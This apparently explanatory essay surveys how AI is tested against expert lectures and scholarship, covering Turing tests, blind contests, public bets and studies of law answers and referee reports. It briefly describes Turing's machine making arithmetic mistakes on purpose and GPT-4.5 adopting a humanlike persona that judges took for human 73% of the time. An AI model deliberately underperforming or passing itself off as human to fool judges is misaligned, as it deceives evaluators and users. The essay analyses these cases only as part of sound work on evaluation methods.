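# Can AI match expert lectures and scholarship, and how should it be tested?

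## What the question asks and what a test needs

People often judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system by asking whether it could give a lecture or write a scholarly paper as good as an expert's. Most of these systems are large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text that can write prose, code and mathematics on request. Researchers call such a model an agent when it runs for many steps with tools such as code, search and files. Scholars have tested these systems in private trials, public bets, blind contests, classrooms and peer review. They have reached different answers, partly because the models change every few months and partly because "as good as an expert's" can mean several things.

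An exam can't show whether AI matches expert lectures and scholarship, because whoever sets it already knows the answers. A lecturer on the fall of the Roman Republic has to decide which facts matter, argue that they do, and put them in an order that a listener can follow. A scholar also has to find an unanswered question worth answering. In the sciences, part of this skill is called research taste, which *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its test gives the model the problem, so it doesn't measure the ability to choose one, which is probably the hardest part to score.

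Most published measures of AI are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. Any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train for, which inflates scores. But a capable agent can also fail over something incidental, such as a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. There is some evidence that models with high benchmark scores can still fall short at real work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs from their own research group, such as planning a research project, and graded them by the standard they expect of staff. The leading models scored 65% on average. The following month, Hong (2026) tried six models in *How good are Fable 5.2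 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the staff standard, including the two at the top of the group's own index of benchmark results.

So people also test AI on tasks closer to a whole piece of expert work. When the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, the management professor Ethan Mollick asked it to reconstruct history's hardest humanities class and do original academic research, among other things (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Trials like this are informal benchmarks, which are tasks that people use to gauge ability without a fixed protocol or scoring rule.

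### Turing's game and Feigenbaum's

The idea of having a judge compare a machine with a person without seeing either goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a parlour game. A man and a woman sit in another room and answer typed questions. An interrogator tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The machine's success was therefore measured against how often a man fools the interrogator. Most later versions drop this comparison, and the judge only has to say which party is human. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five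 minutes.

The game lets the judge ask questions, which someone reading a finished paper or watching a recorded lecture cannot do. Turing compared a two-person version to the viva voce, the oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example dialogue, an examiner asks a poet why "a spring day" would not do as well as "a summer's day", then asks about winter.

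The game also rewards resemblance to a human rather than quality. A machine that did sums instantly and correctly would give itself away, so Turing expected it to make mistakes on purpose. In his sample exchange, the witness takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives an answer that is 100 too low, though it is hard to say whether Turing intended the error.

Half a century later, Edward Feigenbaum (2003) proposed an expert version of the game in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*. He had spent his career on expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge of one field. He thought Turing's version mostly tested breadth, and he wanted to test depth of reasoning. His version uses three fields, for instance astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each, a member of the US National Academies plays against the computer, and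 another member from the same field judges. The judge poses problems and asks for explanations and theories, as they might with a colleague, without knowing which player is the computer. The computer passes if one of the three judges cannot reliably pick out the human.

That is a lenient pass mark, but Feigenbaum himself pointed out that a computer far beyond human experts would fail. It would offer theories that no human had yet reached, so the judge would immediately recognize it as the computer.

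Recent results support the distinction between resemblance and quality. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. ELIZA, a simple pattern-matching chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%, and GPT-4o scored 21% despite being far more capable at scholarly work. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) points out that a perfect imitator should score 50% in this game. A score of 73% suggests that judges have a slightly wrong picture of how people chat.

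Test conditions matter too. In the 36 Finnish-language games of *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, which is about what guessing would give. But when *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) removed the time limit, only one participant mistook the machine for the human. It used an older model, so the lack of a time limit may not fully explain the difference.

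### Five meanings of "as good as an expert"

Turing and Feigenbaum both tested whether a judge can tell machine from human. The phrase "as good as an expert" has at least four other meanings, and each calls for a different test:

1. Indistinguishability: judges cannot tell which work is the AI's.
2. Preference: judges like the AI's work better, or at least as well.
3. Passing the same gate: a journal accepts the paper, or an examiner gives it the expert's grade.
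4. Equal effect: the audience learns as much, or changes its mind as often.
5. Equal contribution: the work adds as much to knowledge.

Any one of these can hold while the other four fail. Suppose a historian and an AI each produce a lecture on the fall of the Roman Republic and a paper that supports it.

An AI's version could be indistinguishable from a historian's and still be worse. It might copy the manner of academic history so well that readers can only guess at the author, yet the same readers might mostly prefer the historian's version, which has the sharper argument. The AI's version might also make no new point, a journal might reject its paper, and students might remember less of its lecture.

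An AI's lecture could also beat a historian's on audience preference but fail every other test. Most people might enjoy it more, even though it is so polished that everyone can tell an AI made it. A faculty committee might then find two invented sources and refuse to put it on the syllabus, and the students might do worse on a test a week later.

A case from outside scholarship shows that work can pass a gate, such as a review, despite obvious faults. Kapoor and colleagues had an AI agent build a simple breathing-exercise app and submit it to Apple's review. Apple approved the app, although its sound switch did nothing and its publicity screenshot had visible formatting errors. A journal could likewise accept a correct but dull paper on the Republic even if any reader would recognise it as machine-made, specialists preferred the historian's paper, it changed no reader's views, and its finding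 had already been published in another language.

A plain set of AI-written drills might achieve equal effect by producing the same exam results as the historian's class. This could happen even if students found the drills tedious and knew an AI wrote them, no committee would approve them as a lecture course, and they contained nothing new.

Contribution on its own is perhaps the most interesting case. Suppose an AI finds a pattern in catalogues of Roman coins that settles a disputed date, but reports it in forty pages of unreadable tables. Readers know that a machine did the work and dislike it, a journal rejects it, and no audience learns anything from it. The finding still settles the date for anyone who works through the tables. Feigenbaum's too-clever computer is another example.

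Contribution is also the hardest of the five to measure, except where a field has a numerical measure of it, as machine learning sometimes does. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training technique that matched the gains from one in a recent human paper the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts reached 15% of those gains. History and philosophy have no such measure, so testers there rely on preference or gates and assume that these track contribution. That assumption may be reasonable, but Kapoor and colleagues are right to ask anyone who runs such a trial to state beforehand which ability it measures and what would follow from success.

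### Which expert, and on which day

Each of these tests also needs to specify which humans the AI is compared with and the conditions they worked under. "An expert" might mean the median member of a profession or the best one alive. The work might be a routine lecture or one that a professor has refined for thirty years, and it might have taken an hour or a year.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of professional work by the AI company OpenAI, compared AI models with professionals who had 14 years of experience on average, on tasks that take them about seven hours. The best model at the time did as well as the professional or better in 47.6% of comparisons, and newer models have since passed 50%. Matching a competent professional's day of work doesn't show that a model can match the best report an accountant ever wrote, just as matching a competent lecturer wouldn't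 show that it can match the best lectures.

Two tests from October 2026 show how much the choice of comparison group can matter. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers for eight machine-learning tasks and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours first. Humans and models had the same budget, 40 hours of computing on one chip within 120 hours overall, and both only designed the experiments, which the same AI agent then carried out. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was still 2.3 times as efficient with its computing time as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This result differs from the 15% in Owen and Bye partly because Jaffe and Sherburn compared AI with what an expert could do in a few days on a problem somebody else had set, while Owen and Bye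 compared it with a published success. The tasks differ as well, so the comparison group cannot explain the whole gap, but "AI beats experts" and "AI falls far short of experts" can both be fair summaries of the same month.

A little arithmetic shows how far the choice between a typical expert and the best of several can move a result. Suppose that an AI's work has a fixed quality, and that it beats the work of a randomly drawn expert 75% of the time. Now draw five experts and let the AI's work face only the best of the five. To win, it has to be better than all of them, and the chance of that is

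0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.75^5 ≈ 0.24,

or about 24%. Against the best of ten the chance is about 6%. For even odds against the best of five, the AI's work would have to beat a random expert's about 87% of the time.

The calculation assumes that quality lies on a single scale, that the AI's work is always equally good, that the five experts are independent draws from the same pool, and that judges always recognise the better work and never call a tie. Most of these assumptions fail in real contests. If the AI's work is better than every expert's three times in four and worse than every expert's otherwise, it beats both a random expert and the best of five 75% of the time. The same happens if the AI's work is always better than every expert's but judges pick the wrong work a quarter of the time. Uneven work and fallible judges both raise the AI's chance of beating the best of five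 above 24%, so testers can't calculate that chance from its results against typical experts and have to measure it directly.

Testers often report little about the people they compare AI with. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images. Of these, 49 gave a human result for comparison, and only one of the 49 stated a time limit for the humans. For tests of chemical and biological knowledge, the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) calls for the experts' specific fields, any bias in recruitment (such as drawing them all from one research group), the time allowed and the time spent. None of these details is specific to chemistry or biology, and a test comparing AI with human lecturers would need all of them.

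### How judges compare the works

Once the testers have chosen a meaning and a comparison group, they need a procedure. The most common is a blind comparison, in which judges assess the works without being told which are by humans and which are by AI. Blinding is rarely perfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but did not change the style, and they concede that experts may have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

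Testers usually summarize such comparisons with the win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which judges prefer one side's work. If the AI wins 40 comparisons out of 100, ties 20 and loses 40, its win rate is 40%, but its rate of wins plus ties is 60%, and testers could report either as the headline result. Epoch AI notes that the public GDPval leaderboard reports both rates. How strongly a win rate supports a claim of equality also depends on the number of works and judges, and on how large a shortfall the testers agreed beforehand to tolerate.

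Judges can score each work against a rubric, a written list of criteria with a scale for each, instead of choosing between two works. Hong and colleagues did this without including human work for comparison, so their 65% is a rubric score. A rubric shows where a work falls short, which a preference alone does not, but judges can give credit only for the criteria that whoever wrote it included.

Rater agreement is how closely different judges' scores or choices match for the same work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that human experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, after spending over an hour per comparison on average. If there were only two possible verdicts, and every expert had the same independent chance of spotting the better work, that chance would have to be about 82% to produce that rate. So even well-paid specialists with plenty of time probably either pick the weaker work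 fairly often or disagree about what makes work good.

Expert time is expensive, so many testers use an AI judge, a language model that scores or ranks the works in place of a human. The automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a small Google model agreed with experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. These figures come close to the agreement among humans, but 32 comparisons is a small sample. A judge can also agree with the experts on most pairs and still tend to favour one side on the rest.

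Human contribution is whatever people supplied to an AI-made work before it was judged: the question, the prompts, the corrections, and the choice among drafts. In the App Store trial, Kapoor and colleagues counted five interventions. Four were needed because of Apple's rules or a software crash, and one because the agent lost track of its login details. Few accounts of AI-written lectures are as thorough, and a reader who does not know who chose the topic or fixed a section cannot tell whose work is being judged.

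Selection among attempts means producing several works and showing only the best, which inflates apparent quality. Suppose an AI's drafts and the experts' works have the same distribution of quality, so that a single draft beats a random expert's work half the time. If someone enters only the best of four drafts, the AI wins 80% of the time, because the expert now wins only by having produced the best of five works. A model can also make the selection, as when Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 choose among four attempts in one of their set-ups.

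## Scholars' informal tests and public wagers

Most people who want to know whether AI can match an expert test it informally rather than in an organised contest. A specialist asks a model for something in their own field, reads the result and publishes an opinion, often within days. Others bet on what AI will have written or discovered by a certain date, which at least makes them say beforehand what would count as success.

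### Two texts on Argentine labour history

In *A small experiment in academic writing*, the historian Lucas Poy (2026) asked two AI models for 1,500 words on how historians have written about labour in Argentina before 1930, a subject he knows very well. He invited readers to look at both texts before he explained how he had made them.

Text A came from Gemini Flash-Lite, one of the cheapest models, which answered a one-sentence prompt in a second or two. For text B, he set Claude Opus 5.5 to work as an agent. He told it to spend 15 minutes on research, keep notes, list any sources it couldn't get, and avoid the filler typical of AI. About 12 minutes later it had 22 PDFs and a list of missing works, and he gave it the six or seven of those that he had on file. The agent worked for another 12 or 13 minutes and wrote all of the text itself.

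Poy says that text A has no glaring errors. That seems generous, since he also says that it describes a turn to microhistory that never happened. The text dates the influence of British Marxist historians to the 1960s and 1970s, but in Argentina it came in the 1980s. It cites no sources, and it calls the field "fiercely contested" without setting out two opposing positions. Poy's most useful check was to imagine the text was about another country. Most of the sentences could stand if Chilean or Italian names replaced the Argentine ones.

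The second run also produced working files. In its notes, the agent recorded how much of each source it had read ("pp. 35–48 only; remainder unread") and which quotations it hadn't checked against the scanned page. A separate file gave the passage and page number behind each claim. A sceptical reader can use these files to check text B claim by claim, but text A has no comparable record.

The two runs differed in the model, the prompt, the time allowed and the access to sources, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered most. It does show that a scholar who tries one prompt on a free chatbot learns little about what a stronger system can do with access to sources. The PDFs were a small human contribution. Poy also compared two AI texts with each other and included none by a historian. Even readers who took text B for human work had just seen it beside an obviously machine-written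 text, which may have made it look better.

### A study plan and an early lecture

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, compared AI with a human expert outside his own field. According to The College Fix's *Penn professor uses AI to generate sociology module*, in 2026 he asked Claude for a plan to study the sociologist Erving Goffman. Claude took account of his background and the time he had, and produced a 12-hour course on Goffman's life, best writings and influence. Fernández-Villaverde judged that even a sociology professor at the "90th percentile" would have done no better. He thought he now understood Goffman about as well as a student who had spent a week on him in a typical master's course.

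He is a good judge of whether the plan suited him. But to rank it above the work of nine in ten sociologists, he would have to know what their plans look like, and a newcomer to Goffman can't easily see what a plan leaves out. The comparison also favours Claude because it wrote for one reader whose background it knew, while a professor usually writes for a class. And much of the teaching came from Goffman's own writings, which Claude selected. His claim about learning would be easier to test, because he could sit the exam that the master's students sit.

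Ethan Mollick tried something similar soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In *Do not fear AI, puny humans*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he had ChatGPT write a short lecture on AI for graduate students, with slides. He thought it did "a perfectly fine job", which amazed him, although he found it short on insight and sharp arguments. He chose the title, experimented with the prompt, reminded the model which slide came next and built the slides according to its instructions.

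He also published the full lecture, so anyone can check his verdict, which seems a little generous. The lecturer keeps answering its own questions to the audience ("Yes, that's right") and twice announces a slide on the future of AI that never appears. The topic may also have helped. One reader replied that ChatGPT had made a glaring error about the USS Indianapolis disaster, a subject the reader knew well.

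Trials like these use tasks that academics actually do, and they produce results while the model is still current, whereas a contest with a panel of judges can take months. A specialist judge such as Poy can also catch mistakes like a movement placed two decades too early. But in each case the person who chose the task also judged the result, and knew that an AI had done the work. That knowledge probably makes judges harsher if they expect AI prose to be hollow, and more lenient if they are astonished that a machine can lecture at all. None of the trials had a human do the same job under the same conditions, so any comparison with experts relied on the judge's memory of what experts produce.

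### The Marcus–Brundage bet

A public bet can fix some of this by setting the terms before the work exists. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks. Gary Marcus is a scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027:

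1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters.
2. Do much the same with new novels.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, without inventing anything.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert.
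7. Write "Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction".
8. Write "Oscar-caliber screenplays".
9. Make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries".
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 add the condition "with little or no human involvement". Ten entirely separate systems would not count, though some tailoring to each task is allowed. A panel that both men accept will decide the outcome. It has broad discretion and can take months to deliberate if needed.

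The loser gives to a charity of the winner's choice, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage loses. At those stakes, Brundage needs a 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%, chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, 54 people on the forecasting site Metaculus collectively gave him a 17% chance on the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

At the end of 2025, Taylor judged in *2025 in AI predictions* that AI could perhaps do the reading task but not any four of the ten. The bet is still open, and the models have improved a lot since then. But Brundage needs at least one of the three tasks that name a prize, even if AI does the other seven, and those three are the hardest to settle.

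The first dispute would probably be over human involvement. Marcus and Brundage suggest a budget of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks for each task. An editor could go through a manuscript several times in ten weeks, and $1 million would pay for a great many drafts. The terms don't specify whether choosing the best draft counts as human involvement. The judges are also allowed to credit AI with a task that no system has attempted, as long as it is technically feasible. That makes sense for video games, but it's hard to see how judges could decide that AI can write a Pulitzer-calibre novel without reading one it has written.

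A real prize wouldn't settle the matter either. *The Part About the Machines* (Tipismana Urbano, 2026) discusses *Donde el agua trabaja*, an award-winning novel by the Peruvian writer David Silva Rojas. The newspaper *El País* reported that Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, had rated the novel 99% AI-generated. If that is right, AI prose has already won a literary award. But *¿Son fiables las herramientas que detectan textos generados con IA?* (La Nación, 2026) examines how reliable such programs are, after similar accusations against Thélyson Orélien, winner of the Fnac novel prize. Even a perfect detector couldn't show how often the author rewrote the prompts or threw chapters away.

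Sales have the same problem. Página 12's *Un estudio revela el porcentaje de contenido generado por IA en libros* (2026) reports that Pangram found signs of AI writing in 29% of 119 bestselling books. An AI-written bestseller is not a clear milestone, because one may already have appeared without anyone being able to prove it.

The mathematical task has the opposite fault, because its standard is clear but very strict. Marcus and Brundage took advice from two specialists and specified 20 papers from different areas, all of which the AI must convert. An AI with an independent 95% chance of converting each paper would convert all 20 only about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

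### The bet on the *Annals of Mathematics*

Another bet has already ended. In March 2025 the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that by 2030 AI would write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Under the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025), the AI could use up to $100,000 of computing per paper but could get no detailed mathematical guidance. Litt was both a bettor and the only judge. Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750, so the bet made sense for Litt only if he was at least 75% sure of winning.

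People have described the standard in different ways. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes Litt as writing in February 2026 of "the best few papers published in 2025". If one trader is right that *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, that is a much higher standard than a typical *Annals* paper. Litt had explained on the betting page that AI would have to produce such papers repeatedly, though one huge result, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, would be enough. He promised to lean towards Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear.

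Litt conceded in August 2026, more than three years early. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, OpenAI had just announced that its Astra model had solved ten open problems. The *Annals* had not accepted an AI-written paper, and Litt said the terms had not yet been met, but he expected them to be very soon. His concession was therefore an expert's forecast, and a fairly credible one because it cost him money.

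In another wager that Taylor lists, two people have each bet $1,000 on whether Litt will say, on the last day of 2030, that AI has generated any interesting mathematical research. Litt has already called the problems that OpenAI's model solved "pretty interesting open questions", so the bet looks close to settled.

### Forecasts, and standards that shift

Forecasting sites ask many people about similar milestones. In January 2025, 29 forecasters answered Metaculus' question about the *Annals*, *When will a computer program be listed as an author*. Their median answer was May 2030, but the middle half of the forecast ran from July 2025 to February 2037. Part of that spread may reflect doubt about journal policy, since a journal could publish an AI's proof and still refuse to name a program as its author. On related questions, the site's forecasters put the first AI-written paper in a top-50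 scientific journal at June 2029, and an AI's solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few mathematical problems with a $1 million prize each, at March 2034.

The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and its proof came more than seven years before that date. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he had got Anthropic's models to prove a generalised version of it in 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). The Metaculus question, however, requires the AI to be "operating independently" and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. A forecaster could therefore be right about the question despite being years out about when AI would prove the hypothesis. Marcus and Brundage's judges would face the same doubt about independence if they considered the proof for task 9, and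 they would also have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and whether a proof can be "paradigm-shifting".

Naming a target in advance still helps. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says people could reasonably ask whether earlier results came from AI solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That doubt is weaker for the Riemann Hypothesis, because people had been naming it as a warning sign for decades.

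Without written terms, people can revise a standard once AI meets it, often without noticing. In the months after ChatGPT's release, Mollick was amazed that AI could write a credible lecture at all, and by November 2026 he was asking it for original academic research. Raising the standard is reasonable as long as people acknowledge the change. They can also set it too high. Marginal Revolution quotes Litt's reply, "Could I? Could you?", to some people who ask whether a model could invent a concept as deep as the scheme, a foundation of modern algebraic geometry.

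A milestone can also mean less than people expected. Litt told Be Giant that he had imagined an AI able to write one *Annals* paper would be able to write any of them, but the models were doing high-quality work in only "a fairly small sliver" of mathematics. He conceded the bet, although he could have used this narrowness to argue that it was about something broader, particularly as Besiroglu's page describes it as a proxy for whether AI has an absolute advantage over top mathematicians.

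## Answers to students and referee reports, judged blind by experts

Short pieces of expert work suit blind comparison because a judge can read dozens of pairs in an afternoon. Researchers have run large trials on the answers professors give students after class and on referee reports, which are experts' written assessments of unpublished papers. Unlike the informal tests, each trial had human experts do the same job as the AI.

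### Forty questions about contract law

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on first-year contract law. Julian Nyarko, one of the researchers, told Stanford University (2026) that the team chose law because it requires judgment. Two opposite answers to a legal question can both be good, so the researchers couldn't just mark answers right or wrong. They invited all 60 professors who had recently taught the course from a particular casebook, a textbook built around court decisions. Sixteen, from 14 US law schools, took part.

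Each professor first wrote eight questions of the sort students ask after class, with a short answer to each. The researchers picked 40 of these, ten each on cases and codes, legal doctrine, hypotheticals, and policy. In one hypothetical, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then shouts "I REVOKE!" through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there. The student asks whether the winner can still claim the prize.

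Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written. The instructions were to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and to avoid research if possible. For the first round, the instructions also suggested imagining a long line of students and an important faculty meeting to get to.

Two AI systems answered the same 40 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had no extra materials. NotebookLM, a Google tool that runs largely on the same model but draws on documents the user supplies, had the casebook.

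Finally, the professors acted as judges. They saw a question with two unsigned answers side by side, in random order, and chose the one they would rather give a student. They could not declare a tie, but they could flag either answer as harmful to learning. A choice took about 45 seconds in testing, and the 16 professors made 2,918 of them. They knew that AI had written some of the answers, but not which. Every pair included at least one AI answer, so the ranking of the professors depends on how each of them did against AI.

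### How the professors voted

Gemini won 75.9% of its comparisons with professors, and NotebookLM won 74.8%. All 16 judges preferred the AI answers overall, and even the most sceptical judge chose them 56% of the time. Gemini's win rate varied little by type of question, ranging from 74% on hypotheticals to 77% on cases and codes. The casebook didn't seem to help NotebookLM. Even on questions that the casebook answers, NotebookLM won only 42% of its comparisons with plain Gemini.

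The 16 professors won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with AI, which put the best of them about even with AI. Luck probably helped whoever came top, so AI might have a slight edge over the same professor on new questions.

The judges also flagged fewer AI answers as harmful, about 3.5% on average compared with 12% for the professors. Individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so at least one was flagged less often than either AI. Judges flagged an answer if they thought it would hinder learning. They didn't have to identify an error, so these figures are not error rates.

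Salinas and colleagues tried to keep length and style from deciding the comparison. They told both AIs to write ideally about 90 words, and between 50 and 108, the range of lengths in the middle half of the professors' first-round answers. They also tidied the typography but left in encouragement to the student because many professors offered it too.

Despite the word limits, length was the only one of the seven text features the researchers measured that was clearly associated with winning. They estimated that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, and otherwise similar, would win about 65% of the time. Answers that were easier to read, or that asked the student more questions, tended to lose. The limits were based on the first round, not on the answers the AI competed against, so the AI had an advantage if professors wrote less the second time. Still, the AI won more often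 than all seven features together predicted, and the gap was largest where those features favoured it least. None of the seven seems to capture how rough an answer typed in three minutes can be, so polish may explain some of the remaining gap.

It is less clear how far the judges shared a standard. When several judges saw the same pair of answers, one by Gemini and one by a professor, any two made the same choice about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on cases and codes, and 65% on doctrine and hypotheticals. Salinas and colleagues treat this as evidence of a shared professional standard because it exceeds a minimum calculated from the share of judges who chose the AI. But under their formulas, agreement can never fall below that minimum, whatever the judges do. If four judges tossed coins, any two would agree 50% of the time on average, and the minimum would average 37.5%.

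Chance is a better baseline. If each judge had picked Gemini 76% of the time without regard to the answers, two judges would have agreed in

0.76 × 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.24 ≈ 0.64,

or 64% of cases. Only the policy questions are well above that. The judges can't have been choosing at random, because then the professors' results would not have ranged from 3% to 51%. But they probably shared only a loose standard, and most of their agreement came from preferring the AI.

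The professors judged the answers in August 2025. To rank other models, including newer ones, the researchers used an AI judge, Llama-4 Maverick, which agreed with the majority of professors about as often as the most typical professor did. It ranked every model above the professors, with Claude Opus 4.7 first. The judge's agreement with the majority is weaker evidence of its reliability than it seems. The majority usually preferred the AI answer to a professor's, so a judge that always chose the AI answer would also have agreed with them most of the time.

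### From tutoring to lectures

Most of these professors would rather give a student the AI's short answer to a standard question than one a colleague had written in three minutes. This is good evidence about a real use of AI, because students do ask quick questions, often when no professor is around. The professors also had strong credentials. Nearly all had tenure, and 38% taught at one of the 14 top-ranked law schools, compared with 22% of the 60 the researchers invited.

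But they were working in a hurry and mostly from memory. With half an hour and the casebook, they might have done much better, while the AI already had most of what it needed. The study also didn't measure learning, as Salinas and colleagues point out, and it included no students. A good tutor often finds out what a student has misunderstood by asking a question back, but the judges saw only single answers.

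The result is even weaker evidence about lectures or legal articles, because someone else had chosen each question, the professor who wrote it had already supplied an answer, and 90 words leave little room for bad organisation.

### Referee reports by paid experts

Writing a referee report is closer to scholarship than answering a student is, because the referee has to understand new research and find its flaws. But it is easy to choose a weak comparison group, since journal referees mostly work unpaid in their spare time. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) suggests that a fairly competent person with a leading model would probably outperform a typical economics referee, who has little incentive to read the proofs. That wouldn't show that AI can match an expert who has read them.

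King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, looked for better referees and used reports from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to review drafts before journal submission. The experts don't know who wrote the draft. The service asks them to read all of it, write at least a page and a half to two pages, and help the author improve it. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their report as high or very high quality. King directs the institute that developed the service, so he had no obvious reason to want its reviewers to do badly.

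The researchers took every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, a total of 124 papers with 134 human reports. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the same guidelines as the humans and no tools, and once with a prompt designed for it and web search, which it used about 12 times per report. It wrote one report each time, so nobody picked the best of several drafts.

AI also did most of the judging, which is the design's main weakness. GPT-5.5, from a different company, compared the two reports overall and then on up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a report won only if it was chosen both times. At first GPT-5.5 was given only the two reports, so it might have rewarded a confident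 misreading of the paper. When the researchers added the full manuscript, it still chose the AI report in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, and it never chose the human one in both orders.

AI judges can favour AI prose, so the researchers also had the human reports rewritten in the AI's style. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) says the AI kept its lead after this change, and also when only reports of similar length were compared. The AI's reports contained no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

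The human evaluation was much smaller. Three former editors of leading journals each compared the same ten randomly chosen pairs, and they chose the AI report in 26 of 30 judgments. Turner says they did not know that one report in each pair came from an AI, which makes the blinding stricter than in the law study. If the 30 judgments were independent, 26 wins would be consistent with a true win rate of about 70% to 95%, but they were not independent because they covered only ten papers, so the uncertainty is larger. Even so, it would be surprising if a bigger panel of editors preferred the human reports.

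Earlier comparisons had been less clear. King and Worthington cite one on 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, in which human referees raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, on 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria, without knowing which were which. Differences in models and journals may explain part of the disagreement.

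The Harvard result concerns reports meant to help an author revise. That job mostly requires thoroughness, which gives an advantage to a model that reads every page with equal attention. King and Worthington did not measure whether following the AI's advice improved authors' papers, nor did they test a referee's other job, which is to help an editor decide what to publish. Turner thinks an accountable person should make that decision. A researcher interviewed for Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* thinks AI is best at finding checkable faults, such as a number in a table that differs from the one in the text, and weaker at judging whether research is new or important.

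### Criticisms of *Nature* papers, one at a time

A judge can prefer one report to another without saying which of its criticisms are true. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) checked this directly by splitting reports into single criticisms. 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 of them. The criticisms concerned 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*.

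The human criticisms came from the journals' published referee reports. The AI criticisms came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which worked as agents on the pre-review manuscript. The agents could read the supplementary files and code and search the web, but the researchers blocked the publishers' websites so they could not look up the published paper or its reviews.

For each criticism, a scientist in the relevant subfield first judged whether it was correct, meaning that the problem existed and the referee had stated it clearly. The scientist then rated the significance of each correct criticism and, if it was at least slightly significant, judged whether the referee had given enough evidence. Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it was correct, highly significant and well supported.

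The scientists then picked the best and worst human referee for each paper and said which AI reviewers matched or beat those referees overall. This last step was not blind, because the question was about the AI reviewers. The AI reviewers' fixed layout of claims and quotations may have revealed which reviews were AI-written even earlier.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were fully positive | Matched or beat the top-rated human overall |
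|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% | 32.1% |
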